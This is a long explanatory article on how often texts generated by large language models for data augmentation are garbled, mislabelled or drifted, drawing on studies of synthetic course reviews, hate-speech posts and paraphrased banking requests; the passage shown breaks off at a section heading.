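# Data augmentation with large language models: how often generated texts are garbled or mislabelled, and why quality varies

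## What language-model data augmentation is and how its output fails

Data augmentation enlarges a training set with artificial examples, either altered copies of real ones or new ones written on request. In text classification, a training example is a text with a label, such as a film review labelled "negative", and a model learns from many such examples how to label new texts. Many developers now use a large language model, called the *generator*, to write the artificial examples. The model that trains on the generator's texts, often a small classifier, is called the *downstream model*.

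People usually augment data because they lack real labelled text. Student course reviews are typically hard to obtain and label because universities treat them as confidential and annotators need a long time to decide which remarks concern the workload and which the teaching. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Aperstein and Apartsin, 2026) cites a literature review of the field in which only two of fifteen studies had released any annotated data. In other cases, text is plentiful but some classes are rare. *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (Inoshita, 2026) compares eleven augmentation methods on seven public datasets. In the most imbalanced dataset, the most common class has more than 500 times as many examples as the rarest.

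*Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy* (Chung, Kamar and Amershi, 2023) gives two practical reasons for using a large language model to generate training examples for a weaker model instead of having it classify texts itself. Running a large model on every incoming text can cost too much, and some organisations do not want to send their texts to an outside provider. A small classifier trained once on generated examples avoids both problems, provided the examples are sound.

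### Word-level edits, the older method

Data augmentation is older than the large language models now used for it. *When Does Data Augmentation Help?* (2026) describes a popular method from 2019 that randomly changes a sentence by replacing some words with synonyms, inserting others, swapping two, or deleting a few. Back-translation translates a sentence into another language and back, which usually produces a paraphrase. With both methods, the new text keeps the original's label.

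A label copied from the original text can be wrong for the edited one. Kang, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Synthetic Text Data Inspection with Provenance Tracking*, give an example from a standard collection of film-review sentences. The fragment "ends up being surprisingly dull" has a negative label. Random deletion turns it into "up being surprising", and the program keeps the negative label even though the only negative word, "dull", has gone. Of the four edited texts they print side by side, they accept the label of only one, "the event is beautiful to see", made from "the movie is beautiful to behold". One of the three they reject is "omit about it by Monday", made from "forget about it by Monday".

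Those four examples are illustrations, so they don't show how often the method fails, but they do show its weakness, which is that the program has no information about which word carries the label. *AEDA* (2021) objected that deletion and substitution lose information, and proposed inserting only punctuation marks. A language model should do better because it can use the whole sentence, and word-level edits remain the natural baseline for testing whether it does.

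### Rewriting, generating to a label, and generating whole pairs

In *rewriting*, the generator is given an existing labelled text, and its output keeps that text's label. Inoshita uses the prompt "Paraphrase the following sentence while preserving its meaning and emotion". For "ends up being surprisingly dull", a good output would be "turns out to be unexpectedly boring", which then enters the training set as another negative review. *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* (2025), which used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this way, gives the standard justification that a paraphrase changes the wording but not the meaning. This is true of paraphrases by definition, but only a check can show whether the generator has returned one.

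*Label-conditioned generation* starts from the label. Chung and colleagues gave GPT-3 the instruction "Write a movie review to cover all following elements", with "positive sentiment" as the element, and give "This is a great movie" as an example of the output. The new text can be checked against the requested label, but there is no original text to compare it with. Many such prompts also include a few *seed examples*, which are real texts of the wanted class for the model to imitate.

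In practice the two are not always clearly separated, and a method's name doesn't reliably show which one it uses. Inoshita describes one method in the benchmark, AugGPT, as paraphrasing each training example. But its printed prompt contains a category, several example sentences and an instruction to write a new sentence that differs from them, which is label-conditioned generation. It is therefore best to check the prompts before comparing error rates between studies.

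A third product is a complete pair of an instruction or question and its answer, which developers use to train chat models and other assistants. To build a medical training corpus, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (*MeditronFO*, 2026) showed the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b five sample questions and asked for a "brand new, unique, and clinically accurate" one with a detailed answer. For multiple-choice items, the model writes the question, the lettered options and an answer that names one letter as correct. A wrong answer is the counterpart of a wrong label in classification, but these pairs can also have faults with no such counterpart, such as a question with two defensible answers.

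### Five ways to fail

The table shows an example of each kind of failure for the same review fragment, "ends up being surprisingly dull", which is labelled negative. The outputs are made up for illustration.

| Failure | What it means | Possible output | Does "negative" fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled | Unreadable, cut off, or not an example at all | "By the end it turns out to be" | Impossible to say |
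| Mislabelled | Readable, but the assigned label is wrong | "turns out to be surprisingly moving" | No |
| Semantic drift | The rewritten text no longer means what the original meant | "ends up being needlessly cruel" | Yes |
| Out of scope | Belongs to none of the labels, or to another domain | "The film runs for two hours." | No label fits |
| Near-duplicate | Almost the same as a text already in the set | "ends up being surprisingly boring" | Yes |

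Some of these failures overlap. "Surprisingly moving" has both drifted from the original and acquired a wrong label, whereas "needlessly cruel" has drifted to a different complaint, so its label is still correct. Drift applies only to rewriting, because it is measured against an original. A near-duplicate can be a perfectly good sentence, and its fault shows only when it is compared with the texts it resembles. A refusal, where the generator returns an apology instead of a review, counts as garbled even if it is grammatical.

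Chung and colleagues found out-of-scope texts in GPT-3's output. One was a supposed film review consisting of the title "Jurassic World Fallen Kingdom". Another was a supposed news headline that read "Valid News", which was the name of the label.

Readability and correct labelling are separate properties that are easily confused. For example, deleting "not" from "I do not like stand-up", a sentence used by Kang and colleagues, leaves a grammatical sentence that is now positive but still labelled negative. By contrast, "of a surprising dullness it is, at ending" is clumsy but clearly negative, so a negative label would be correct. Even a truncated text can keep its label. In the corpus of 10,000 course reviews that Aperstein and Apartsin generated with gpt-5-nano, 841 stopped short because they hit a cap on output length, but a review cut off during its second complaint still contains the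 first. A grammar checker will therefore miss many wrong labels and reject some usable texts, and a single "quality score" that combines the two properties is hard to interpret.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) divide the field differently in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*. They use "validity" for whether a text is well formed, "fidelity" for whether it keeps the intended meaning, and "diversity" for whether the set avoids repeating itself. None of the eight representative works on text data they examined reported validity with a dedicated measure, though two covered it in part. This is weak evidence about augmentation in particular, because the eight include several web-corpus and alignment projects. Still, they warn that truncation and formatting faults persist in large pipelines even with better models, and the 841 clipped reviews support that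 warning.

### Label fidelity and label noise

*Label fidelity* is the share of generated texts whose assigned label is correct. If $\tilde y_i$ is the label assigned to text $i$ and $y_i$ the label it deserves, then over $n$ texts

$$\text{label fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[\tilde y_i = y_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Wrong labels in a training set go by the name of *label noise*, and the noise rate is one minus the fidelity.

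The formula does not specify which texts to count in $n$. Suppose that 200 generated reviews contain 10 garbled texts, 10 out-of-scope ones, 18 with the wrong sentiment and 162 good ones. Fidelity is 81% if $n$ includes all 200 texts, but 90% if it includes only the 180 to which a label could apply. For most of their tasks, Chung and colleagues estimated label accuracy with an *oracle classifier*, a model trained on plentiful real data. Such a classifier has to assign one of the available labels to every text, even a bare film title, so out-of-scope texts can be included in $n$ unnoticed and counted as correct by chance.

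The error rate also depends on whether one counts labels or reviews. Aperstein and Apartsin asked for reviews with one to three labels each, because a student may praise the lectures and criticise the exam in the same paragraph. If one label in ten were wrong and the errors were independent, 19% of the reviews with two labels would have at least one wrong label.

Two training sets with the same noise rate can differ in how their errors are distributed. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) distinguishes three patterns. Under *random* noise, every label has the same probability of being flipped. Under *class-dependent* noise, the probability depends only on the text's true class, so a table can describe the pattern fully, with the entry $T_{ij}$ giving the probability that a text of true class $i$ is labelled $j$. Under *text-dependent* noise, which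 the literature calls instance-dependent, the probability also varies between texts of the same class, so no such table can describe the pattern fully.

*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) attributes class-dependent noise to similarity between classes, and text-dependent noise to examples that are difficult or of poor quality. Generated data has both. When Chung and colleagues asked GPT-3 for sentences giving the background of a medical paper, many began "The purpose of this study was", which is how authors state an objective. These errors are class-dependent because they all label objectives as background, a similar class. The lost "not" is text-dependent because that edit can only spoil sentences that contain a negation. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025), which uses examples from crowd workers, predicts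 that random slips will be easy to repair and errors on hard texts less easy. The pattern of errors also affects what a downstream model learns from the noise.

In label-conditioned generation, a mislabelled example arises when the model writes a text that doesn't fit the label it was given, whereas in ordinary annotation a crowd worker attaches the wrong label to an existing text. The mismatched pair looks the same in the training set, but the remedy may differ, since a developer can correct the label or discard the text and generate another.

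### Reading a rate from a hand check

Nobody reads a hundred thousand generated texts. Researchers draw a random sample, judge each text in it, and report the share with errors. For a sample of $n$ texts with an observed error rate $\hat p$, the usual approximate 95% interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

With 20 errors in 200 texts, $\hat p$ is 10% and the margin is about 4 percentage points, so the true rate plausibly lies between 6 and 14%. Halving that margin would take four times as many texts. Smaller samples give much wider intervals. A clinician who checked 60 items for Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues found factual errors in six, which is also 10%, but the interval is 5 to 20%.

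The formula breaks down when the checker finds no errors, because it then returns a margin of zero. A different calculation helps. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 clean texts in a row would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. A spotless sample of 300 is thus still compatible with a true rate of about 1%, which in a set of 100,000 texts means a thousand errors. (As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after a spotless sample is $3/n$.)

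Comparing generators takes more data than estimating the error rate of one. If one generator shows 10% errors and another 15%, each in a sample of 200 texts, the 5-point difference has a margin of error of about 6.5 points, so it could be due to chance. Class-dependent noise is even harder to detect. If 200 texts are spread evenly over 20 classes, each class has ten texts, and a class in which half the texts are wrong adds only 2.5 points to the overall error rate.

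None of these margins accounts for the checker's own mistakes, which can be as common as the errors being measured. In the user study by Kang and colleagues, participants misjudged between 10 and 15% of the texts when compared with labels from one of the paper's authors. A checker who misjudges 10% of texts would report an error rate of about 10% even if the dataset had no errors.

### Before and after filtering

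Most pipelines discard some of the texts they generate, so the error rate depends on whether it is measured before or after filtering. If a generator writes 1,000 texts, 100 of them with wrong labels, and a filter removes 60 of those along with 40 good texts, the remaining 900 contain 40 errors. The error rate is 10% before filtering, which measures the generator alone, and 4.4% afterwards, which measures the generator and filter together.

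*MeditronFO* reports in unusual detail what its filters removed. One of its generated sets began with 214,648 questions. The pipeline first dropped 16,131 multiple-choice questions (about 7.5%) because they had no answer options. It then dropped another 13,918 because gpt-oss-120b failed to reach the answer in the key in any of eight attempts. After the removal of a small number that overlapped with public tests, 184,540 remained. A reader who sampled only the released set would find no questions with missing options and might conclude that the generator never makes that mistake.

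The share of texts that a filter removes also can't be used as the error rate. The eight-attempt test rejected 7.7% of the multiple-choice questions in that set, but it also rejected 8.4% of the questions with human-written answer keys in the same corpus. Some of those keys may be wrong, but in other cases the answering model presumably failed on a hard question with a correct key.

The corpus also has two overall error figures, which are not comparable. The clinician rejected 16.7% of the 60 items. Later, two language models acting as judges flagged 9.7% and 12.2% of much larger samples. Between the two checks, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had begun to regenerate truncated answers and drop items whose answers never matched the key, so the lower rates could reflect better filtering. They could equally reflect more lenient judges or chance, since the interval for the 60-item sample runs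 from 9 to 28%.

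## Human checks of texts written to fit a given label

To check a text written for a given label, a person reads it and decides which label fits, ideally without knowing which label was in the prompt. Aperstein and Apartsin had three people do this for a sample of their synthetic course reviews. The readers usually found the requested topic in a review, but usually did not find the requested sentiment.

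### Labels, attributes and one prompt

Each label in the corpus pairs a topic with a sentiment towards it (positive, neutral or negative). The 20 topics include workload, exam fairness and lecturer quality. For each review, a program first drew the number of labels, with a 30% chance of one, 40% of two and 30% of three, and then drew the topics and sentiments at random.

The program also drew 15 attributes for each review, so that two reviews with the same labels would not sound alike. Some describe the imaginary student and the course, such as the student's background or how quickly marked work comes back, and others set the tone or length. A fixed template combined the labels, the attributes and a standing instruction about realism into one prompt for gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025. Generating all 10,000 reviews cost about 44 US cents. Aperstein and Apartsin estimate that paying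 people to annotate the roughly 20,000 labels would have cost about $5,000, which may explain why people checked only a sample.

Some attributes in this design express opinions that can conflict with the labels. In one example from a preliminary test, the labels include a positive sentiment towards interest, but the attribute for the student's motivation is that the course "fit the schedule more than the interests". The generator followed the attribute, and the student in the review took the operating systems course "mostly because it fit my schedule, not because OS was my thing". Because the program draws labels and attributes independently, some such contradictions are bound to occur.

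The realism instruction may also have kept some reviews from expressing all their labels. Aperstein and Apartsin developed it over three rounds. In each round, a language model guessed which of 60 reviews were real, and an editing step could then rewrite the instruction to avoid the features that had identified reviews as synthetic. The procedure tested how real the reviews looked, not whether they expressed their labels. The final wording includes "Do not try to cover every aspect [topic]" and asks for a focus on one or two things the student would remember, but about three in ten prompts contain three labels.

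### What the three annotators found

The annotators read 300 reviews with 610 labels in total. For each label, they saw the topic but not the sentiment, and marked whether the review expressed that topic and, if so, with what sentiment. By majority vote, they found the topic in 70% of cases (95% interval 66 to 74%) and the requested sentiment in only 38% (34 to 43%).

Aperstein and Apartsin do not state whether the 38% is a share of all 610 labels or only of those whose topic the annotators found. If it covers all labels, the sentiment was right for about 54% of the topics found. If it covers only the topics found, 27% of all labels were right in both parts. Aperstein and Apartsin compare the figure directly with an auditor's rate that covers all labels, so the first, more favourable reading is more likely. Even 54% is poor, because picking one of the three sentiments at random would be right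 33% of the time.

The auditor was gpt-5.2, instructed to be strict. In a separate sample of 250 reviews with 501 labels, it found the topic for 77% of labels and the right sentiment for 42%, close to what the annotators found. A more lenient auditor, gpt-4.1-mini, scored the whole corpus and judged on average 58% of a review's sentiments correct. The choice of auditor therefore matters a good deal, although part of the gap arises because the 58% is averaged over reviews and the 42% over labels.

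The strict auditor found every sentiment right in only 21% of the reviews. If each label had a 42% chance of being right, regardless of the others in the same review, the expected share would be about 22%. The errors are therefore spread across the corpus, and discarding a small batch of bad reviews would not remove them.

The hand check probably understates the problem. The annotators judged only topics that were in the prompt, with no decoy topics to reveal whether an annotator tended to answer yes. The check also could not count opinions that the generator added without being asked. These may be common, since attributes such as slow email support or thin explanations of marks correspond to topics on the list. One review in the corpus is labelled only for difficulty and materials, but it also includes the complaint that "feedback came too late to be useful". A downstream model trained on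 this review wrongly learns that it contains nothing about feedback quality.

Cut-off texts are a much smaller problem. The 841 reviews that hit the cap on output length averaged 100 words, against 119 for the complete reviews, and only 7% had three labels, compared with 33% of the others. The lenient auditor scored both groups about the same (0.573 on average for the cut-off reviews and 0.577 for the complete ones), which suggests the cut-off reviews were not missing more of their requested content. When Aperstein and Apartsin regenerated the 841 with a higher cap, none were cut off, though a higher cap would not have corrected the wrong sentiments.

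### One generator at 42% and at 76%

The same paper reports a much better result for the same generator. To test whether their method depends on one supplier, Aperstein and Apartsin ran 150 prompts through four generators and had gpt-5.2 check the results as strictly as before. It found the requested topic in 92 to 97% of cases. The sentiment matched the request in 76% of cases for gpt-5-nano, 79% for Meta's llama-3.3-70b, 86% for Google's gemini-2.5-flash and 90% for Zhipu's glm-4.6. All four models date from 2024 or 2025.

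The ranking of the four models is uncertain. The rate for glm-4.6 covers only 251 labels, while the others cover 315. Aperstein and Apartsin report that this model returns empty output in its default mode, and that they had to switch off its reasoning to get usable texts. If the 64 missing labels counted as failures, its rate would fall from 90% to 72%, the lowest of the four. The small gap between gpt-5-nano and llama-3.3-70b could be due to chance.

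The puzzle is the 76% for gpt-5-nano, which is the generator that wrote the corpus. Counting two smaller checks, the same auditor judged texts from this project on four occasions:

| Texts judged by gpt-5.2 | Labels | Topic present | Sentiment matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 25 reviews | 44 | 77% | 32% |
| Corpus sample, 250 reviews | 501 | 77% | 42% |
| 30 reviews made directly from the corpus prompt | about 60 | 100% | 74% |
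| Rerun of 150 prompts with gpt-5-nano | 315 | 94% | 76% |

The difference between 42% and 76% is far too large to be due to chance, and the appendix on the rerun does not explain it. According to the appendix, all four generators ran through a common interface, with one set of prompts and one auditor. But it omits gpt-5-nano's settings in the rerun and does not specify whether the 150 prompts contained the full set of attributes and the realism instruction.

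Elsewhere, Aperstein and Apartsin attribute the lower rate to "large-scale generation", but they do not describe a mechanism, and none is obvious. Each review comes from its own request, so the ten-thousandth should be no harder to get right than the first. The pilot had only 25 reviews and an even lower rate, which also counts against this explanation. The realism instruction cannot be the whole cause either, because the 30 reviews made directly from the corpus prompt contained every requested topic.

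This leaves how the corpus and the pilot were produced. For the corpus, gpt-5-nano ran with minimal reasoning, low verbosity and a tight cap on length. If the rerun used the default settings, the model had more opportunity to plan each review around its labels.

Sentiments could also easily have drifted if the reviews were rewritten after generation, but two versions of the paper disagree on whether they were. In the earlier version, from May 2026, Aperstein and Apartsin described a second step, a "refinement" of each draft review to remove signs of synthetic writing while trying to preserve the labels. In the later version, they state that nobody rewrote individual reviews and that only the shared instruction changed. The benchmark scores in both versions are identical to the fourth decimal, so the versions evidently describe the same corpus, and only one account of how it was made can be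 right. Both this explanation and the one based on the settings are guesses, because Aperstein and Apartsin tested neither.

Some evidence suggests that the texts themselves differ and that the auditor did not just become more lenient. A classifier trained on the corpus to detect topics had an F1 score, which combines missed topics and false alarms, of 0.38 on new texts from gpt-5-nano and 0.28 on held-out reviews from the corpus. This would follow if the new texts matched their labels more closely, but an easier mix of topics could have the same effect.

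Anyone measuring a dataset's label fidelity should therefore sample the finished dataset. A test batch from the same generator can give a very different result, even with the same kind of label and the same auditor.

A developer can also check each text during generation and request another if the label doesn't fit. *Label-Consistent Data Generation for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis Using LLM Agents* (2026) compares this method with ordinary prompting on four aspect-based sentiment datasets, using the same model and instructions for both, and reports that the method with checks preserved the labels better.

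### Hate speech on request

Hate speech labels can also be wrong in two ways. A text written as a hateful post about religion may not be hateful, or it may attack people for something other than their religion. Casula and Tonelli (2024) checked for both errors by hand in *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*.

The study started from 1,000 real posts in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which contains English posts from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. The prompt was "Write a hateful social media post about", followed by one of seven categories such as age, race or disability. For non-hateful posts, the prompt left out the word "hateful". The study used four small generators: OPT, T5, and the versions of each trained further to follow instructions, OPT-IML and Flan-T5. It tested each generator in two ways, either training it on the 1,000 posts first (fine-tuning)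 or putting three seed examples in the prompt. It tried both methods with and without the category in the prompt, which made 16 set-ups.

Each set-up produced about 100,000 texts. A classifier trained on the 1,000 real posts then discarded every text whose predicted label differed from the requested one. Two annotators read 70 of the remaining texts per set-up, 1,120 in all. Their figures therefore reflect both the generator and the classifier's filtering.

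In four of the 16 set-ups, every text they read was nonsense. The filter had let these texts through because, like an oracle classifier, it had to give every text one of the labels. In the other twelve set-ups, the hateful or non-hateful label was correct in 74 to 96% of texts. For five combinations, the annotators could compare prompts with and without the category:

| Generator and method | Correct label, without → with category | Realistic, without → with category | Right category |
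|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, seed examples | 81% → 90% | 70% → 83% | 39% |
| OPT-IML, seed examples | 81% → 90% | 73% → 79% | 57% |
| T5, fine-tuned | 74% → 83% | 30% → 80% | 59% |
| Flan-T5, fine-tuned | 74% → 94% | 41% → 81% | 66% |
| Flan-T5, seed examples | 87% → 89% | 86% → 84% | 36% |

More texts had correct labels in all five rows when the request named a category. With 70 texts per set-up, a single nine-point difference could be due to chance, but increases in all five rows are less likely to be. The texts often fit the wrong category, however. For example, a request for a hateful post about age produced an insult to white men, which is hateful and realistic but belongs under race.

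The generated course reviews matched their assigned topic more often than their assigned sentiment, whereas the texts here matched their hateful or non-hateful label more often than their topic, probably because the filter checked for hatefulness but not for topic. All four generators date from 2022 or earlier and have at most 1.3 billion parameters, so the rates are out of date.

### Hate speech in other words

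In *Delving into Qualitative Implications of Synthetic Data for Hate Speech Detection*, Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2024) asked larger chat models (Llama-2 Chat 7B, Mistral 7B Instruct and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct) to paraphrase posts from the same corpus, so each output took its label from the original post. They chose this method partly because developers often block models from writing hateful messages from scratch. As with texts written to fit a label, two annotators read each output and decided whether it was hateful and which groups it was about.

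The annotators first read 500 posts, a quarter of them real, and guessed whether a person or a model had written each one. They were right 88% of the time. They could often recognise model-written posts by their stiff, polite wording, as when a crude demand to stop became "kindly halt this conduct". Both annotators knew model-written text well, so other readers might do worse.

They then read 3,000 paraphrases, 1,000 from each generator, half of them made from hateful posts. Only 1 to 2% had faulty grammar, and 4 to 5% made no sense given ordinary knowledge of the world. More often, the generator refused or described the post instead of rewriting it. These outputs, which count as garbled, made up 14% of those from Llama-2 Chat, 11% from Mistral and 5% from Mixtral.

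Wrong labels were much more common than bad grammar. Almost half of the 3,000 paraphrases no longer matched the label of the original post, and most of these had changed from hateful to not hateful. Some of them were refusals or descriptions, which the annotators always counted as not hateful. A classifier trained on the original posts also rejected roughly nine in ten of the paraphrases labelled hateful. That figure is probably too high, because the original posts were full of slurs, which the paraphrases lacked.

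Some posts changed in the other direction, often because the paraphrase lost the sarcasm. One original mocked the idea that brown people who defend their homes are "barbaric", but its paraphrase said in earnest that such resistance is savage.

The paraphrases also tended to drop the targeted groups. With Mixtral, more than a third no longer mentioned the group or groups in the original. Mentions of gender, race and sexuality declined most, and mentions of religion and disability less. When the original post was about several groups, more than half of the paraphrases kept only one or none. A paraphrase can lose its group and still be offensive, so checking only the hateful label would miss part of this loss.

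### Is safety training to blame?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and avoid offensive language. Casula and colleagues suggest that this safety training at least partly explains why the paraphrases were so mild. Of their three generators, only Llama-2 Chat had official safeguards. It failed to produce a paraphrase more often than the other two, and its paraphrases of hateful posts lost their hatefulness slightly more often. They also suspect that safety training explains why mentions of some groups disappeared more than others, since gender, race and sexuality are common targets in hate-speech data and a model may have learned to avoid them most.

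The results of Casula and colleagues also show the limits of this explanation. Mistral, which had no official moderation, failed on 11% of posts and Llama on 14%, a difference about as large as chance could produce. All three generators heavily softened hateful posts. They also differ in size and training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of safety training. That would require giving the same posts to one model before and after the training, which Casula and colleagues did not do.

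The older generators, OPT, T5 and their instruction-following versions, never had the safety training of a chat assistant, so such training can't explain why they write harmless text when asked for hateful text. Casula and Tonelli requested 50,000 hateful posts from Flan-T5 with three seed examples in the prompt, and only about 300 of the results passed the filter as hateful. After fine-tuning on 1,000 real posts, the same model produced at least 10,000 that passed. The filter was unreliable and let nonsense through, but a difference this large suggests that a model can write harmless text simply because it was trained on little hateful text.

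Stylistic habits, such as a tendency to use formal words, could have a similar effect in paraphrasing, whether or not the model was trained to avoid harm. If a slur carries most of the hatred in a post, replacing it with a formal word removes most of that hatred. In the paraphrases made with Mixtral, neutral terms such as "individuals" and "woman" replaced slurs as the words most typical of hateful texts.

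Labels can also be wrong for reasons other than safety training. A complaint about a heavy workload is harmless, so no safeguard should prevent gpt-5-nano from writing one, yet the sentiment labels of the course reviews were wrong more often than right. For hate speech, safety training plausibly explains the outright refusals, but it is unknown how much of the softening it explains.

### Generator errors and human disagreement

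People disagree about whether a post is hateful or a course review is negative, so some of the apparent errors may come from the annotators. Researchers measure agreement with statistics such as Cohen's kappa (for two annotators), Fleiss' kappa (for more) and Krippendorff's alpha. All three are 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance.

For the sentiments in the course reviews, Fleiss' kappa was only 0.49. If the annotators used the three sentiments about equally often, any two of them chose the same one about 66% of the time. A simple model shows what this means for the error rate. Suppose that each annotator reads the sentiment correctly with probability $q$ and otherwise picks one of the two wrong answers at random. Two annotators then agree with probability

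$$q^2 + \frac{(1-q)^2}{2} = 0.66,$$

which gives $q = 0.8$. The majority of three such annotators is right about 90% of the time. Correcting for their mistakes raises the share of correct sentiments, where the topic is present, from 54% to about 59%. Most of the errors therefore belong to the generator. The correction would be larger if the annotators tended to make the same mistakes, for example by all reading a mild complaint as neutral.

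For the topics, Fleiss' kappa was 0.70, and the same kind of calculation implies that the majority vote was almost always right. But two of the three annotators agreed much more closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.87) than either did with the third (0.60 and 0.66). The majority vote therefore largely reflects the opinion those two shared, and the third had little influence on the 70%.

In Casula and Tonelli's check, the disagreement between annotators is about as large as some of the error rates. Alpha for the hateful label, measured on a tenth of the sample (112 texts), was 0.76. If the sample was split evenly between the classes, this means that the two annotators disagreed on about 12% of the texts. On this evidence, a set-up with 90% correct labels can't be distinguished from one with 96%, or even from a perfect one. Annotators agreed more about the categories, with an alpha of 0.83, and between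 34 and 64% of the texts missed the requested category, so most of these errors must come from the generators.

The paraphrases are harder to assess. An alpha of 0.70 for the hateful label implies that the two annotators disagreed on perhaps 10 to 15% of the texts, while nearly half of the texts changed label. However, the original labels came from different people, whose votes Casula and colleagues had averaged. If the new annotators were less inclined to call a post hateful than the original ones, some labels would have changed even if the generator had copied every post word for word. Casula and colleagues think such disagreements explain some of the changes from not hateful to hateful. They could have measured the effect by mixing unaltered posts into the sample and counting how many changed label.

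## Human checks of paraphrased and rewritten texts

Nearly half of the paraphrased hate-speech posts no longer matched their labels. By contrast, Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2023), in *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification*, accepted every paraphrase ChatGPT wrote of ordinary requests to a bank. The generator explains part of this difference, but much depends on what the label describes and how strictly the reader compares the paraphrase with the original.

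### ChatGPT and Falcon on the same banking requests

A banking chatbot has to identify what a customer wants before it can answer, a task called intent classification. In 2020, Larson and colleagues paid crowd workers to paraphrase 30 requests, three for each of ten intents such as opening hours or account balance. Cegin and colleagues repeated the study, replacing the workers with ChatGPT (a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5) and Falcon-40B, then one of the leading open language models.

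Each model contributed 1,950 paraphrases per round. In the plain condition, the prompts in all three rounds asked only for paraphrases. In the other condition, the prompts also listed forbidden words to force more varied wording, with three words in the second round and six in the third. Both conditions shared the first round.

| Generator and condition | Collected | Left after automatic removal | Invalid on reading | Usable |
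|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, plain | 5,850 | 5,170 | 0 | 5,170 |
| ChatGPT, forbidden words | 5,850 | 5,143 | 0 | 5,143 |
| Falcon-40B, plain | 5,850 | 3,784 | 887 (23%) | 2,897 |
| Falcon-40B, forbidden words | 5,850 | 2,253 | 607 (27%) | 1,646 |

The automatic step removed blank texts, duplicates and, in the second condition, texts with forbidden words. ChatGPT's plain condition had 20 blanks and 610 duplicates. Removing them should leave 5,220 texts, which is 50 more than the paper reports, but the difference is too small to matter here. Crowd workers repeated themselves less, with 442 duplicates among 6,091 texts.

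Falcon often did not paraphrase the customer's request. Some outputs were comments that began "As an AI language model", and others answered the customer, such as "Which bank do you mean?" for "When is the bank open". Both kinds are garbled texts, because they are not customer requests. Other outputs missed the intent of the request, so they are mislabelled. Cegin and colleagues give only a combined total of 23% for all three kinds, so the rate of wrong labels cannot be worked out. Falcon also ran with ChatGPT's settings, including a penalty on repeated words, and different settings might have improved its results.

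ChatGPT used a forbidden word in 167 of 1,950 texts (8.6%) when the prompt listed three, and in 331 of 1,950 (17.0%) when it listed six. If each word had the same independent chance of appearing, doubling the list would raise the rate from 8.6% to 16.4%, so there is little sign that ChatGPT followed each ban less reliably when the list was longer. A forbidden word doesn't make a label wrong, but these violations show that even a generator with no recorded meaning errors can fail to follow part of its instructions.

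### One checker and a generous standard

One author judged the paraphrases with the original request on screen and discussed doubtful cases with the others, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would have disagreed. The same procedure rejected about a quarter of Falcon's texts, which shows that the checker did not simply approve everything. Still, the zero rejections for ChatGPT depend on what the checker was willing to accept.

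About 5% of ChatGPT's paraphrases were oddly phrased, usually because they were very formal. One request about opening hours became "At what moment do the bank employees arrive to commence their workday?", although staff may arrive well before the bank opens. Another paraphrase asked for "the telephone directory of my financial establishment", which is more than one phone number. A strict reader would call both semantic drift, but both still express the right intent. Their labels are therefore correct, which may be enough for training an intent classifier.

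In a larger follow-up, *Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance*, Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2024) had five models from 2023 paraphrase texts from six datasets of news, reviews and spoken commands. They read half of the output, about 71,000 texts if that means half of the main collection, and found no paraphrase that had lost its meaning or label. But two of the datasets grade reviews on a five-step scale, where softening "terrible" to "poor" could move a review by a step. Anyone looking for such shifts in tens of thousands of texts would almost certainly find some, so the result is good evidence that large changes of meaning were rare but weak evidence about small ones.

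About 1% of the output from the three open models (Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-70B and Platypus-70B) was malformed or empty, while none of ChatGPT's was. GPT-4, although stronger than ChatGPT, had the highest rate, about 5%, when its prompts reused unusual earlier paraphrases as the texts to be paraphrased. Texts can also drift from their original meaning when this is repeated over several rounds.

### Stricter readers

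Some recent studies judged paraphrases more strictly because even a small change of meaning would spoil their results. For *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) needed pairs of sentences with the same meaning but different wording. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased 300 English sentences from news, textbooks and travel guides. The prompt forbade even slight changes of meaning, such as turning "sometimes" into "often" or "outbreak" into "epidemic". For 97 of the sentences, the first attempt failed an automatic similarity filter and the model had to try again.

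Native speakers then corrected 12 of the 300 final paraphrases (4%, with an interval of 2 to 6%), 11 of them because the meaning had changed. The median correction changed one word. Two readers independently judged 100 of the sentences and agreed on all of them, but only one needed correcting, so they mostly agreed about sentences with nothing wrong.

This 4% is not comparable with the zero for GPT-3.5, so it doesn't show that a model from 2026 paraphrases worse than one from 2023. Karne's readers had instructions to reject any omission, weakening or addition that altered the claim. The paraphrase in which bank staff "arrive to commence their workday" would probably have failed by that standard too.

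Two other checks found similar rates. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), three researchers compared reworded instructions for a software agent with the originals. They accepted 319 of 328 (97.3%), and none of the rejected ones had changed the action or the goal. In *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026), native speakers of several languages accepted between 91.2% and 97.5% of paraphrased stereotypes. To catch readers who approved everything, that check included ten mismatched pairs, such as a stereotype next to the paraphrase of a different one.

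How much harm drift does depends on the task. If the original's label is correct, then

$$P(\text{wrong label}) = P(\text{drift}) \times P(\text{label changes} \mid \text{drift}).$$

The share of wrong labels depends on how often paraphrases drift in meaning and how often that drift changes the correct label. If 4% of paraphrases drift, only 0.4% of labels are wrong when one drift in ten changes the customer's intent, but 4% are wrong when every drift changes the correct answer. Hate speech did badly on both factors, because the paraphrases drifted often and the generators tended to remove the hatefulness.

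### Numbers in word problems

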